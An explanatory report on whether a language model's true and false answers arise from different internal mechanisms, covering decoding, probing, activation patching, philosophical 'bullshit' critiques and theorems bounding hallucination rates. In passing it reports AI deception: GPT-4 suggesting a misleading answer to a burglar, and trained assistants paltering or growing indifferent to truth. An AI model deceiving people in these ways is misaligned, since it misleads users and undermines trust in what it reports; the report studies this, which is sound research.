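# Whether correct and incorrect language model outputs come from different internal mechanisms

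## What is being asked, and how a model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text and generates writing one short piece at a time. It answers many factual questions correctly and others wrongly, in the same fluent tone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

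The wording of those dates doesn't distinguish them from a correct one. The open question is whether the computation that produces a false answer differs from the one that produces a true answer, and if so, whether the difference tracks truth or only something that usually goes with truth, such as how often the subject came up in training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) disputes the view that models "know what they don't know", meaning that right and wrong outputs come from distinct internal processes, so a detector can tell them apart. A rival view is that all output is the same plausible guesswork, which often happens to be right. The disagreement is partly about evidence and arises partly because "mechanism" has several meanings.

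### From question to next word

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers.

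Every layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can take in content from "Australia" and "capital", though never from a later position. A feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, link these blocks to the retrieval of stored facts. Each part adds its output to the vector already there:

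new vector = old vector + attention output + feedforward output

The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. Each component adds its output to the hidden state, so the last hidden state is a sum of contributions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use this sum to work out what each component adds directly to the final prediction.

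The model then compares the last hidden state at "is" with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score z, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Suppose the network gives Canberra a probability of 0.55, Sydney 0.35 and Melbourne the remaining 0.10 (the numbers are invented, and each city is treated as one token). The network's computation for this token ends there, and a separate rule picks one of the cities. Greedy choice takes the most probable token, so the answer is always Canberra. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about 35 runs in 100 give Sydney.

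The software can adjust the draw by dividing all the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying the formula. At a temperature of 0.5, the three cities get probabilities of about 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and at 2 they get 0.45, 0.36 and 0.19. Another setting, nucleus sampling, which *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes along with its alternatives, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 removes Melbourne, and a threshold of 0.5 leaves only Canberra. The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Models trained to reason step by step use the same loop to produce a long stretch of working before the answer.

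Sampling complicates the comparison of right and wrong answers. When a model answers Canberra on one run and Sydney on the next, both answers come from identical hidden states. They differ only because of the random draw, which no inspection of the network up to that point could predict. Cheang and colleagues used greedy choice, which removes the draw. The remaining errors are more interesting because explaining them requires examining the hidden states. For example, if the invented figures were swapped, so that Sydney had 0.55 and Canberra 0.35, greedy choice would give Sydney every time, and the hidden states would have to explain why Sydney ranked higher.

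Training fits a model to text, and no term in the training objective refers to the world, so the model's probabilities are not designed to indicate truth. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes high probability as meaning "typical, not correct". Sydney could receive a large share of the probability simply because texts about Australia mention it so often. This reasoning covers only the objective, however, and only experiments can show what forms inside a network that meets it well.

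### What "a different mechanism" could mean

One reading concerns the decoding procedure, the loop just described. On this reading, errors would come from a different mechanism if the software ran different steps for them: a database lookup for some answers, say, and a guess for the rest. The evidence would be a branch in the code. A plain language model has no such branch, so the answer is no, and it takes no experiment to find out. (A product that searches the web before some replies changes the text that goes into the loop. The loop stays as it was.)

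A second reading concerns the processing route, meaning the components and flow of information that produce a particular answer. This is close to Barez and colleagues' use of "mechanism" for the organisation of internal states and transformations that together produce a behaviour. Two answers can share a decoding procedure but differ in route. Cheang and colleagues give the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", which a model can complete correctly with "Honolulu" by drawing on what it has learned about Obama. For "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", the model may have learned almost nothing about the subject, but it still outputs "Portland". To show a difference in route, an experimenter has to intervene at the same place in both cases and get different effects. For example, blocking attention from the person's name should change the first prediction a lot and the second very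 little.

The Obama example also shows that the route by which a model produces an answer does not by itself determine whether the answer is true. The names Obama and Chicago often occur together in training text, and the resulting association can produce both the true sentence "Obama taught in Chicago" and the false one "Obama was born in Chicago". Cheang and colleagues call errors like this associated hallucinations, and errors like Portland unassociated hallucinations.

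Under the most demanding reading, the question is whether the model has a truth signal, meaning internal information that tracks whether an answer is true beyond what familiarity, confidence or wording would predict. The two sentences about Obama and Chicago are a suitable test pair because both involve the same person and city. A signal would count if it separated the true sentence from the false one in many such pairs, including pairs about subjects that weren't used to find it. A detector of unfamiliar names would not count, even if it caught most errors, because it would also flag lucky guesses about obscure people and miss confident mistakes about famous ones. A truth signal could also exist when a true and a false answer follow the same route, since some other part of the hidden state might mark one of them as false.

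### Errors, lies and unfaithful answers

Hallucination here means a plausible output that is factually wrong, whatever its internal cause. Kalai and colleagues use the word in much the same way, but usage in the field is loose. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Their own definition, stricter than most, excludes answers that express doubt. They classify the remaining errors by rewording the question. If the model answers correctly under some rewording, the error is a "semantic illusion"; if it never does, and never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation".

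In medicine, confabulation is a false account that a patient gives to fill a gap in memory, with no intent to deceive. In this report, a model's confabulation is an answer constructed from learned patterns without awareness that it may be wrong. People disagree about whether the word fits all model output or only some of the errors.

Here, a lie is a falsehood that a model produces while representing it as false. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a 2024 experiment by Hagendorff in which a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to another room, although it had the real location. A model that makes an honest error need not represent its answer as false. It may hold the right answer, or it may hold no useful information. A detector that catches lies could therefore fail completely on honest errors, and its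 success with lies is little evidence of whether errors leave a trace.

An answer can also be unfaithful to a document that the user supplies. According to Kim and colleagues, early research on text generation used "hallucination" mainly for this kind of error. Faithfulness is independent of truth. If a user supplies a novel in which Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks which city is the capital in the novel, the answer "Canberra" is true of the world but unfaithful to the text. Kalai and colleagues call errors that contradict the prompt "intrinsic". For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, although the word in the prompt has only one. "Extrinsic" errors contradict the training data or outside reality. The main subject here is extrinsic errors in their simplest setting, which is factual questions that a model answers from memory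 (what training left in its weights), without a document or search.

### The instruments

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from hidden states. A researcher might run a model on a thousand statements, half of them true, and record the hidden state at one layer after the last word of each. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of the numbers in each state, so that it is high for true statements and low for false ones, and tests its accuracy on statements left out of the fitting. Barez and colleagues recommend also training the same classifier on randomly assigned labels as a control. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to memorise.

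Activation patching changes a model's computation instead of reading it. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter saves the hidden states from that run. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one hidden state, at one layer and position, with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that state was enough, in this context, to account for the difference between the two answers. Repeating the swap across layers and positions shows where the difference is located. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

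Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. To work around this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few active at a time. Each direction is a candidate feature, such as "mentions of basketball". Researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it, then test the label by strengthening or suppressing the direction and watching how the output changes. The reconstruction is approximate, and the labels are interpretations. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50% of the dictionary hardly ever activates in a poorly tuned autoencoder.

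Researchers usually evaluate error detectors by AUROC. The detector scores each answer by how likely it is to be wrong, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose three errors score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The error scores higher in eight of the nine pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

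A detector can have a high overall AUROC and still do poorly on one type of error. On a LLaMA model, Cheang and colleagues found AUROCs of roughly 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones. On their questions, LLaMA-3-8B made 7,381 unassociated errors and 1,406 associated ones. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones would score 0.85 on that mixture, despite doing little better than chance on one error in six.

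### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that some information is available in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. Later layers may not use the information from an earlier layer. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may succeed by detecting which word is present. A probe for truth could similarly succeed by detecting how familiar the subject is.

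Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, construct a small example in which a correct probe can mislead. The right answer is 0 or 1, equally often, and the hidden state contains it exactly. The model always gives option 0 a score of 0. It gives option 1 a score of −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when the right answer is 1. Option 0 therefore always wins, and the model is wrong half the time. A probe on the hidden state is right on every one of those errors, but this doesn't show that the answer was lost between the hidden state and the output scores, because the score of option 1 still reveals it.

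Their experiments concern facts stated in the prompt, which is an easier setting than recalling facts from memory. Each trial pairs names with tasks, adds distracting text and asks for one name's task. When the model gpt-oss-20B answered wrongly, a probe picked the right task 73% of the time. In a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, they compared classifiers fitted to the final hidden state with classifiers fitted to the output scores. At the end of training, the hidden state showed no detectable advantage on the model's errors, though with 193 wrong trials the comparison could have missed a modest one.

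Researchers have to alter a model's hidden state to find out whether the model uses the information a probe reads. One method is to delete the probe's direction from the hidden state and check whether answers get worse. If they do, the deleted information probably mattered, provided the deletion removed little else. Unchanged performance is ambiguous, because the model may have used a second copy of the information stored elsewhere. Researchers can also push the hidden state towards the answer that the probe reads. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this in the fully trained Pythia-1.4B and corrected 67% of its wrong answers, compared with 8% for an equally strong push in a wrong direction. They caution that this result does not show that the model uses that direction without intervention.

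## The argument that every output is produced in the same way

In December 2023 Andrej Karpathy, an AI developer then working at OpenAI, wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs do" and called language models "dream machines" (reproduced in Willison, 2023). In his account, a prompt starts a dream, which the model continues from its hazy recollection of its training text, usually with a useful result. People call the result a hallucination only when it is factually wrong, although the model produced it in the same way as any other output. If this account is complete, there is no point in looking for a separate mechanism behind errors, because the same process also produces correct answers.

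Karpathy's own point was narrower. Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* quotes a later part of his post, which separates the bare model from an "LLM Assistant", a product like ChatGPT. Karpathy considered the assistant a more complex system that did have a hallucination problem. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* lists remedies from the post, including comparing several answers to the same prompt and "decoding uncertainties from activations". Decoding uncertainties this way would be useless if hidden states looked the same for correct and incorrect outputs. So the remark is best read as a claim about the decoding procedure and about how people use the word "hallucination", though others have made stronger claims.

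### Indifference, reference and mimicry

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that shows no regard for whether it is true, such as the answer of a student who hasn't done the reading and wants to sound knowledgeable. If ChatGPT has no intentions, they argue, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text that passes for human writing, so its aim is to convince. Either way it is indifferent to truth, which is enough for what they call soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, and they say only that ChatGPT may qualify. They object to both "hallucination" and "confabulation" because the words suggest that something unusual happens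 when an answer is false. They point out that the model predicts the next token in the same way when the answer is true.

Alvarado (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know*, traces the trouble to a theory of meaning. According to the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris developed in the 1950s, the company a word keeps is enough to establish its meaning, without any look at what the word refers to. Programmers can turn this into numbers by sliding a window along a large body of text, recording which words occur close together, and compressing the counts into a vector for each word. In one such set of vectors, the nearest neighbours of "queen" include "princess", "Elizabeth" and "king". The vectors also solve analogies by arithmetic:

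male − king + queen ≈ female

No step in this links the word "queen" to any actual queen. Alvarado argues that language models inherit the gap, so that even their true sentences are true by accident. The system has no means of checking a claim by reasoning or by observation, a condition that Alvarado compares to "a built-in aphasia", fluent speech without understanding. (Current models learn their word vectors during training and do not import a ready-made set, but the point about reference doesn't depend on that.)

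In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, describes how one process could produce both correct and incorrect answers. The example is an AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer, which correctly identified Shearer as the bass player in *This Is Spinal Tap* but described Shearer, who comes from Los Angeles, as British. Marcus compares the output to a form with blanks for nationality, profession and claim to fame, which the model fills with words that often occur near such a name. The model gets the claim to fame right because "Shearer" and "Spinal Tap" occur together in many texts, but it gets the nationality wrong because words for actors, comedians and musicians also often occur near "British". In Marcus's view, the models have no database of records or model of the world to check either answer against.

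### The premises, one by one

These writers disagree about a good deal, but the core of the case can be set out in five steps.

1. A language model produces every answer, true or false, by the same decoding procedure.
2. No step of that procedure compares the answer with the world.
3. Whether an answer is true depends on the world.
4. So nothing in the procedure distinguishes true answers from false ones.
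5. So true and false answers have the same internal cause, and nothing inside the model bears on which is which.

Step 1 is correct, and further training doesn't change that, since it alters the weights and leaves the loop alone.

Steps 2 and 3 are also correct. They establish that no hidden state can amount to truth, because whether a sentence is true depends on the world as well as the sentence. If the Australian parliament moved the capital to Sydney tomorrow, a model trained last year would still compute the same hidden states for "The capital of Australia is" and give Canberra the same probability, but the answer "Canberra" would now be false. A model can at most contain information that usually agrees with the truth.

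Step 2 describes only what happens when the model answers, and leaves out training. Many of the people who wrote the training text had looked at the world, or had read someone who had, and training transferred some of what they found into the weights. Hicks and colleagues accept that if people's writing is more accurate than chance, true sentences will tend to be more likely continuations than false ones. Alvarado's word "accidentally" therefore seems too strong. A printed tide table has no contact with the sea, but we don't call its correct entries accidental, because somebody compiled it by a method that usually works. Alvarado could answer that the reader, not the table, has to connect each entry to a harbour. This may well be right about meaning, but it doesn't make the table any less reliable.

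Step 4 follows if "procedure" means the loop. Step 5, the step that matters here, does not follow from step 4. A hypothetical calculator that adds two single digits illustrates why. For every sum, it reads the two keys, passes the digits to its adder and displays the result. Inside the adder, one circuit handles sums that need no carry, and another handles sums of 10 or more. The carry circuit is faulty and always returns 12, so the calculator correctly displays 8 for 3 + 5 but incorrectly displays 12 for 8 + 5. "It passes the digits to its adder and displays the result" is a true description of both sums, but it doesn't explain the error. An engineer with a voltmeter on the carry circuit could explain it, and could also predict errors without doing any arithmetic.

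The calculator can also be right by luck, as when it displays 12 for 7 + 5, and the voltmeter flags that answer too. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 go through the faulty circuit, which gets 38 wrong and 7 right. As an error detector, the voltmeter has an AUROC of 0.94 (counting ties as half), although it measures only which circuit is active and doesn't distinguish the faulty circuit's right answers from its wrong ones. The machine therefore has one outer procedure and two processing routes, but no signal that represents whether an answer is correct. A language model has no carry circuit, but its attention and feedforward components contribute more to some answers than to others, depending on the prompt, and this could have the same effect as a branch.

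The example shows only that the inference is invalid. A language model might still process right and wrong answers in the same way, but step 5 needs evidence about the inside of the network, and the first four steps do not provide it.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the general mistake the "Redescription Fallacy", which is to argue that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity, or be a good model of it, merely because its operations can also be described in humbler terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction. Grzankowski (2024) makes a related objection in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. Engineers train these models to predict tokens, but prediction is common to all their outputs, whether about baseball or baking, so it can't explain what is particular to any of them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) uses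 the same reasoning to defend its results on model behaviour. Its researchers could not use next-token prediction to explain in advance why three differently trained models should behave differently, since all three predict tokens.

Marcus's version is less exposed to this objection because it is about the processing route. It claims that co-occurrence drives both right and wrong answers. Experiments can test that claim, and the results described above partly support it. Cheang and colleagues' detectors did little better than chance on associated hallucinations, which resemble the "British actor" error, but much better on unassociated ones. Shearer's biography may also contain an unassociated hallucination. It gave the bass player's name as David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls, and Marcus could find no one called David Stanhill. It is hard to be sure about either error because Google's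 AI Overviews, which produced the biography, draws on search results as well as the model's memory.

### Whether a trace of truth would amount to concern for it

Someone who holds the bullshit view can accept the calculator example and keep most of their position. If researchers found a direction in the hidden states that perfectly separated true answers from false ones, they could reply that this doesn't show the model cares about being right. An examiner might learn to spot a bluffing student's invented answers by the student's blush, but the blush wouldn't show that the student cared about being right. Hicks and colleagues accept that a bullshitter can be more accurate than chance, and they say that where ChatGPT tracks truth, it does so indirectly and incidentally.

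The reply is fair, but making it means giving up step 5. An examiner who can use the student's blush to tell good answers from bad ones has found an internal difference between them, and the question here is whether language models have such a difference. Whether to call that difference concern is a separate question that depends on what concern requires.

If bullshitting requires beliefs and intentions, measurements of hidden states are unlikely to settle whether language models do it. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* argues that the charge is a category error, because Frankfurt's concept presupposes a speaker capable of knowledge and belief, and language models are not. Hicks and colleagues anticipated a similar objection. They note that a rock doesn't care about truth either, and that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces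 sentences that look like assertions. That makes "bullshit" a reasonable description of the text, but it isn't evidence about the computation that produced the text.

Concern for truth could also mean, more modestly, that information about truth controls what the model outputs. Such a model would change or withhold an answer that its hidden states marked as false, even when the false answer would please the user more. This kind of concern comes in degrees, which researchers can try to measure. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduced a "Bullshit Index" to quantify a model's indifference to truth, and also sorted outputs into four types: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. The tests included 2,400 scenarios spanning 100 AI assistants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers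 train a model towards answers that people rate highly, made bullshit significantly worse. Prompting a model to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular.

These results support Hicks and colleagues' worry about products built to convince. But the decoding loop was the same before and after the extra training, so it can't be what determines how indifferent a model is. If training can raise indifference in this sense, it could presumably also lower it.

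The argument from design has a similar weakness. Hicks and colleagues suggest that a model might get something like intentions from the way training selects among its possible behaviours, much as selective breeding gives an animal's traits a purpose. On that reasoning, a developer who trains a model to give correct answers, or to decline when it has none, also gives it a purpose that involves truth. This holds only to the extent that the training rewards accuracy, rather than answers that look accurate to a rater. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) also thinks that the dispute depends partly on function, and finds that three earlier published replies did not fully answer Hicks and colleagues on their own terms. Routledge then argues that their case is incoherent in its aims and has implausible implications.

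### Shameless guesses

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander proposed an account that doesn't rely on indifference. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that models say false things for the same reason that pupils do in exams. Pupils who don't know the answer to a multiple-choice question will guess. But if asked who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico, almost none would write "John Smith", because it would be embarrassing, even though a common name has perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right and a blank has none. A model has no such inhibition, and over trillions of tokens of training even wild guesses are sometimes right. Alexander therefore thinks the interesting question is why models ever decline to guess, and his answer is that companies later train them to decline.

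This account, like Karpathy's, starts from the claim that a new model guesses at everything. It disagrees with the end of the five-step argument, because Alexander holds that the model can tell to some extent how poor its guess is. The original title was "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked Alexander out of it, arguing that a liar has a better answer to hide, while the model's "John Smith" is its real best guess.

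Two parts of the account need correcting or qualifying. Alexander writes that training does not punish wrong guesses, but a reader replied on Astral Codex Ten that a model in training doesn't commit itself to single tokens at all. The penalty depends on how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

penalty = −ln P(actual next token)

With the invented probabilities used earlier, the model's penalty is 0.60 if the text continues with "Canberra" (0.55) and 1.05 if it continues with "Sydney" (0.35). The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. For a blank after "my friend Mr.", the model therefore does best by spreading the probability thinly over thousands of surnames. The guess comes later, when the software picks one. This helps Alexander's broader point, because the thin spread is a visible difference between guessing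 a surname and knowing one.

The evidence that a model "knows" it is guessing is weaker. Alexander relies on reports that features related to deception become active while a model hallucinates. But these labels are interpretations, and a feature labelled "deception" might also respond to fiction or doubt. Another reader doubted that an internal difference would amount to knowing, since human brains can respond differently to true and false memories without the person being aware of it.

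### The shifting sense of "confabulation"

Several of Alexander's readers wanted to call these errors confabulations but disagreed about what the word meant. One took it to mean knowing the right answer and giving a different one. Another defended the medical sense, which the memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch sum up as "honest lying".

In machine learning, "confabulation" has acquired a narrower meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D, even though the instructions are identical. Their method looks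 for this instability by measuring how much the meaning varies between sampled answers. They distinguish confabulations from consistent errors caused by common misconceptions in the training data, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think these are different mechanisms with a similar symptom, and that grouping them together as hallucination is unhelpful.

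Other definitions place the boundary differently. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes a confabulation as an answer that a model gives without enough knowledge to support it, and treats inconsistency as the result. This definition combines a cause with a symptom, but the cause can occur without the symptom. A model that knows nothing about a person might still give the same made-up birthplace every time. Under Kim and colleagues' rewording test, a model that finds the right drug target with some wordings but not others has a "semantic illusion", while Farquhar and colleagues would call its wrong answers confabulations if they changed from run to run.

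So whether language models "only ever confabulate" depends on the definition of "confabulate". If the word covers any answer that a model constructs from learned patterns without awareness that it may be wrong, the claim may be true, even if there are large internal differences between answers. The claim is false under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, which excludes correct answers and stable errors. A finding about confabulations in their sense can't show how a model arrives at a misconception that it repeats on every run.

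### True and false memories in people

Human memory is a useful comparison because it is reconstructive too. People rebuild a past event from fragments, associations and general knowledge, and *Disentangling False Memories* attributes false memories to this same process. Psychologists can induce false memories with lists of related words. After hearing "water", "ice", "wet" and "freeze", many people are sure they also heard "cold", which was not on the list. According to *True and False DRM Memories*, some will even say which of two voices read it.

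Cabeza, Rao and colleagues (2001), in *Can medial temporal lobe regions distinguish true from false?*, scanned the brains of twelve students during such a test. The students had watched a video in which a man and a woman took turns reading the lists. They accepted 88% of the words they had heard, 80% of the related words they had not heard, and 12% of unrelated new words. The researchers compared brain activity only for the heard words and unheard related words that the students had accepted, so the response was the same in both cases. The hippocampus, a structure central to memory, was about equally active for true and false memories. The left parahippocampal gyrus, a neighbouring region, was more active for the true ones and responded to falsely remembered words much as it did to new words.

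This is a counterexample to step 5, because a shared reconstructive process produced identical answers with a measurable internal difference. Cabeza and colleagues interpret the difference as the recovery of sensory detail, such as the speaker's voice, which exists only for words the students really heard. The difference is therefore a sign of something that usually accompanies truth rather than a direct sign of truth.

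Later findings are also mixed. *Evidence of memory from brain data*, a review, reports that the networks behind true and false memories overlap considerably, and that there is mixed evidence that sensory detail separates them. *Retrieval, Monitoring, and Control Processes*, which used a more powerful scanner, found no significant difference between incorrect and correct answers, and suggests that the same reconstructive processes may support both. In another experiment, reanalysed in *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, the hippocampus responded more strongly to true memories than to false ones when people were highly confident. The researchers who ran the experiment interpreted this as the difference between recollecting an event and only finding a word familiar.

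These brain results are not evidence about language models, which did not hear a list of words read aloud. The results are also averages over many trials and several people, and they could not be used to classify a single memory as true or false. An error detector for a language model has to classify each answer.

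## What learning theory says about where errors come from

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a system can learn from examples, examines how training can produce a model that makes errors even if the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that fits its training text well will still generate some kinds of falsehood. Their proof compares writing true statements with classifying statements as valid or invalid, a task whose errors statisticians already understand well.

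### From generating to classifying

Suppose the only possible statements have the form "X was born on this date", where X is one of 1,000 people. Ignoring leap years, each person has one true statement and 364 false ones. People write about everyone's birthday equally often and never make mistakes. The training sample includes the birthdays of 800 people, which the model memorises. For the other 200, the sample includes only their names, so the model mentions each of them as often as anyone else but spreads the probability evenly over 365 dates. As a result, 19.9% of the statements it generates are false.

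The same model can also act as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the statement's probability is above 1 divided by the number of false statements, here 1/364,000. Half of the test consists of true statements, sampled in proportion to how often people write them, and the other half consists of false statements picked at random. A memorised birthday has a probability of 1/1,000, so the classifier labels it valid. Each possible date for one of the other 200 people has a probability of 1/365,000, which falls just below the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects every false statement, but it also rejects 200 true ones, which make up 10% of the test.

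The theorem connects the two error rates:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is its misclassification rate on the "Is-It-Valid" test just described. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the text. Both are 0.8 in the example, so δ is 0 and the bound is 2 × 0.10 − 0.003, or 19.7%, just under the true error rate of 19.9%.

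The proof deals separately with the two mistakes that a classifier can make. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/364,000. The statement appears in the test with a probability of only half of 1/364,000, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The other mistake is to reject true statements, such as the 200 missing birthdays. These make up 20% of the text, so a calibrated model has to put 20% of its probability on statements below the threshold. At most 1,000 of those statements are true, each with a probability of at most 1/364,000, so together they account for at most 0.3%, and the rest of the 20% goes to false statements.

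Without δ the theorem would be wrong, because some models never make errors. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the bound on a model that always outputs "I don't know". The model's err is 0, but its δ is close to 1, because it puts all its probability on a sentence that makes up little of the text. A model that only recited the 800 known birthdays would also make no errors, and its δ would be 0.2.

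Ordinary training discourages both of these models because the penalty described earlier is lowest when probabilities match frequencies. If the model gave the 800 known birthdays a total probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8, its average penalty would be about 0.04 higher, and scaling those probabilities down would remove the excess. Kalai and colleagues show that δ always equals the rate at which this kind of rescaling changes the average penalty. A model trained to a minimum of this penalty should therefore have a small δ, if it is flexible enough to rescale its probabilities this way.

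### Facts seen once

Nobody knows what share of the facts a real corpus is missing, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it. If we set aside a random training example, its fact is missing from the rest of the corpus only if it appeared exactly once. The share of examples whose facts appear exactly once therefore estimates how often the next example will contain a new fact.

Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times and two local councillors' once each, sr is 2/10, or 20%, even though two of the four people appear only once.

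The theorem for arbitrary facts assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others, and that "I don't know" is always valid. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

|E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if it varies), which is 364 for birthdays. Take an invented corpus of 100 million examples, 20 million of which state a birthday that occurs nowhere else. The singleton rate is 0.20, the second term is 0.005 and the third, an allowance for chance in the sampling, is 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model would thus give a false answer at least 18.0% of the time, on questions that come up as often as they do in the text. A companion result guarantees that some calibrated model errs no more than about 20.1% of the time, so the lower bound can't be far off. The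 theorem needs a large corpus, however. With 10,000 examples the third term would be 0.90 and the bound would be useless.

Spelling is different because it has a pattern. A model can learn to reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" without having seen that sentence, since the correct spellings recur throughout its training text. Its misclassification rate is then close to zero, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will make spelling mistakes. Capital cities follow no pattern, but they appear so often in training text that almost none are singletons, and models rarely get them wrong.

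Misclassification can also come from a poor model, one whose design can't capture the relevant distinction however much text it has read. A trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the two before it, can't use the first word of "She lost it and was completely out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If sentences beginning with "She" and "He" are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a poor model in this sense also explains the miscounting of Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as a few tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells it out letter by letter and gets it right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, gives the same possible explanation for invented book and article titles, since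 real titles usually appear in many places.

### The original result and later tests

The singleton bound comes from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A good predictor should expect "sandwich" after "tuna", but if it made up sentences like this, nearly all of them would be false. They proved that a calibrated model generates such falsehoods at a rate at least close to the share of facts that appear only once in training. Their analysis left out prompts and "I don't know" responses, which the 2025 paper added. Further training can reduce hallucination at the cost of calibration, so they don't consider it inevitable, despite the title.

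Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on film data. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 entries that listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As they raised the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. A rate below 100% is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose too. They also fine-tuned transformers on short biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made the models overconfident about facts they had learned well, and cut hallucination by up to 40%. The reduction was significant in six of the eight configurations.

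Rare facts can also help a model to be right about something new. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then tested them on results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models made more correct discoveries when their training sets contained more facts that appeared only once. In their theory, discoveries and hallucinations both come from the probability that a model gives to statements it has never seen. If half of the plausible candidates are true, the model should produce one hallucination for every discovery. Karpathy's single-process account seems right for these outputs, at least as an explanation of where the errors originate.

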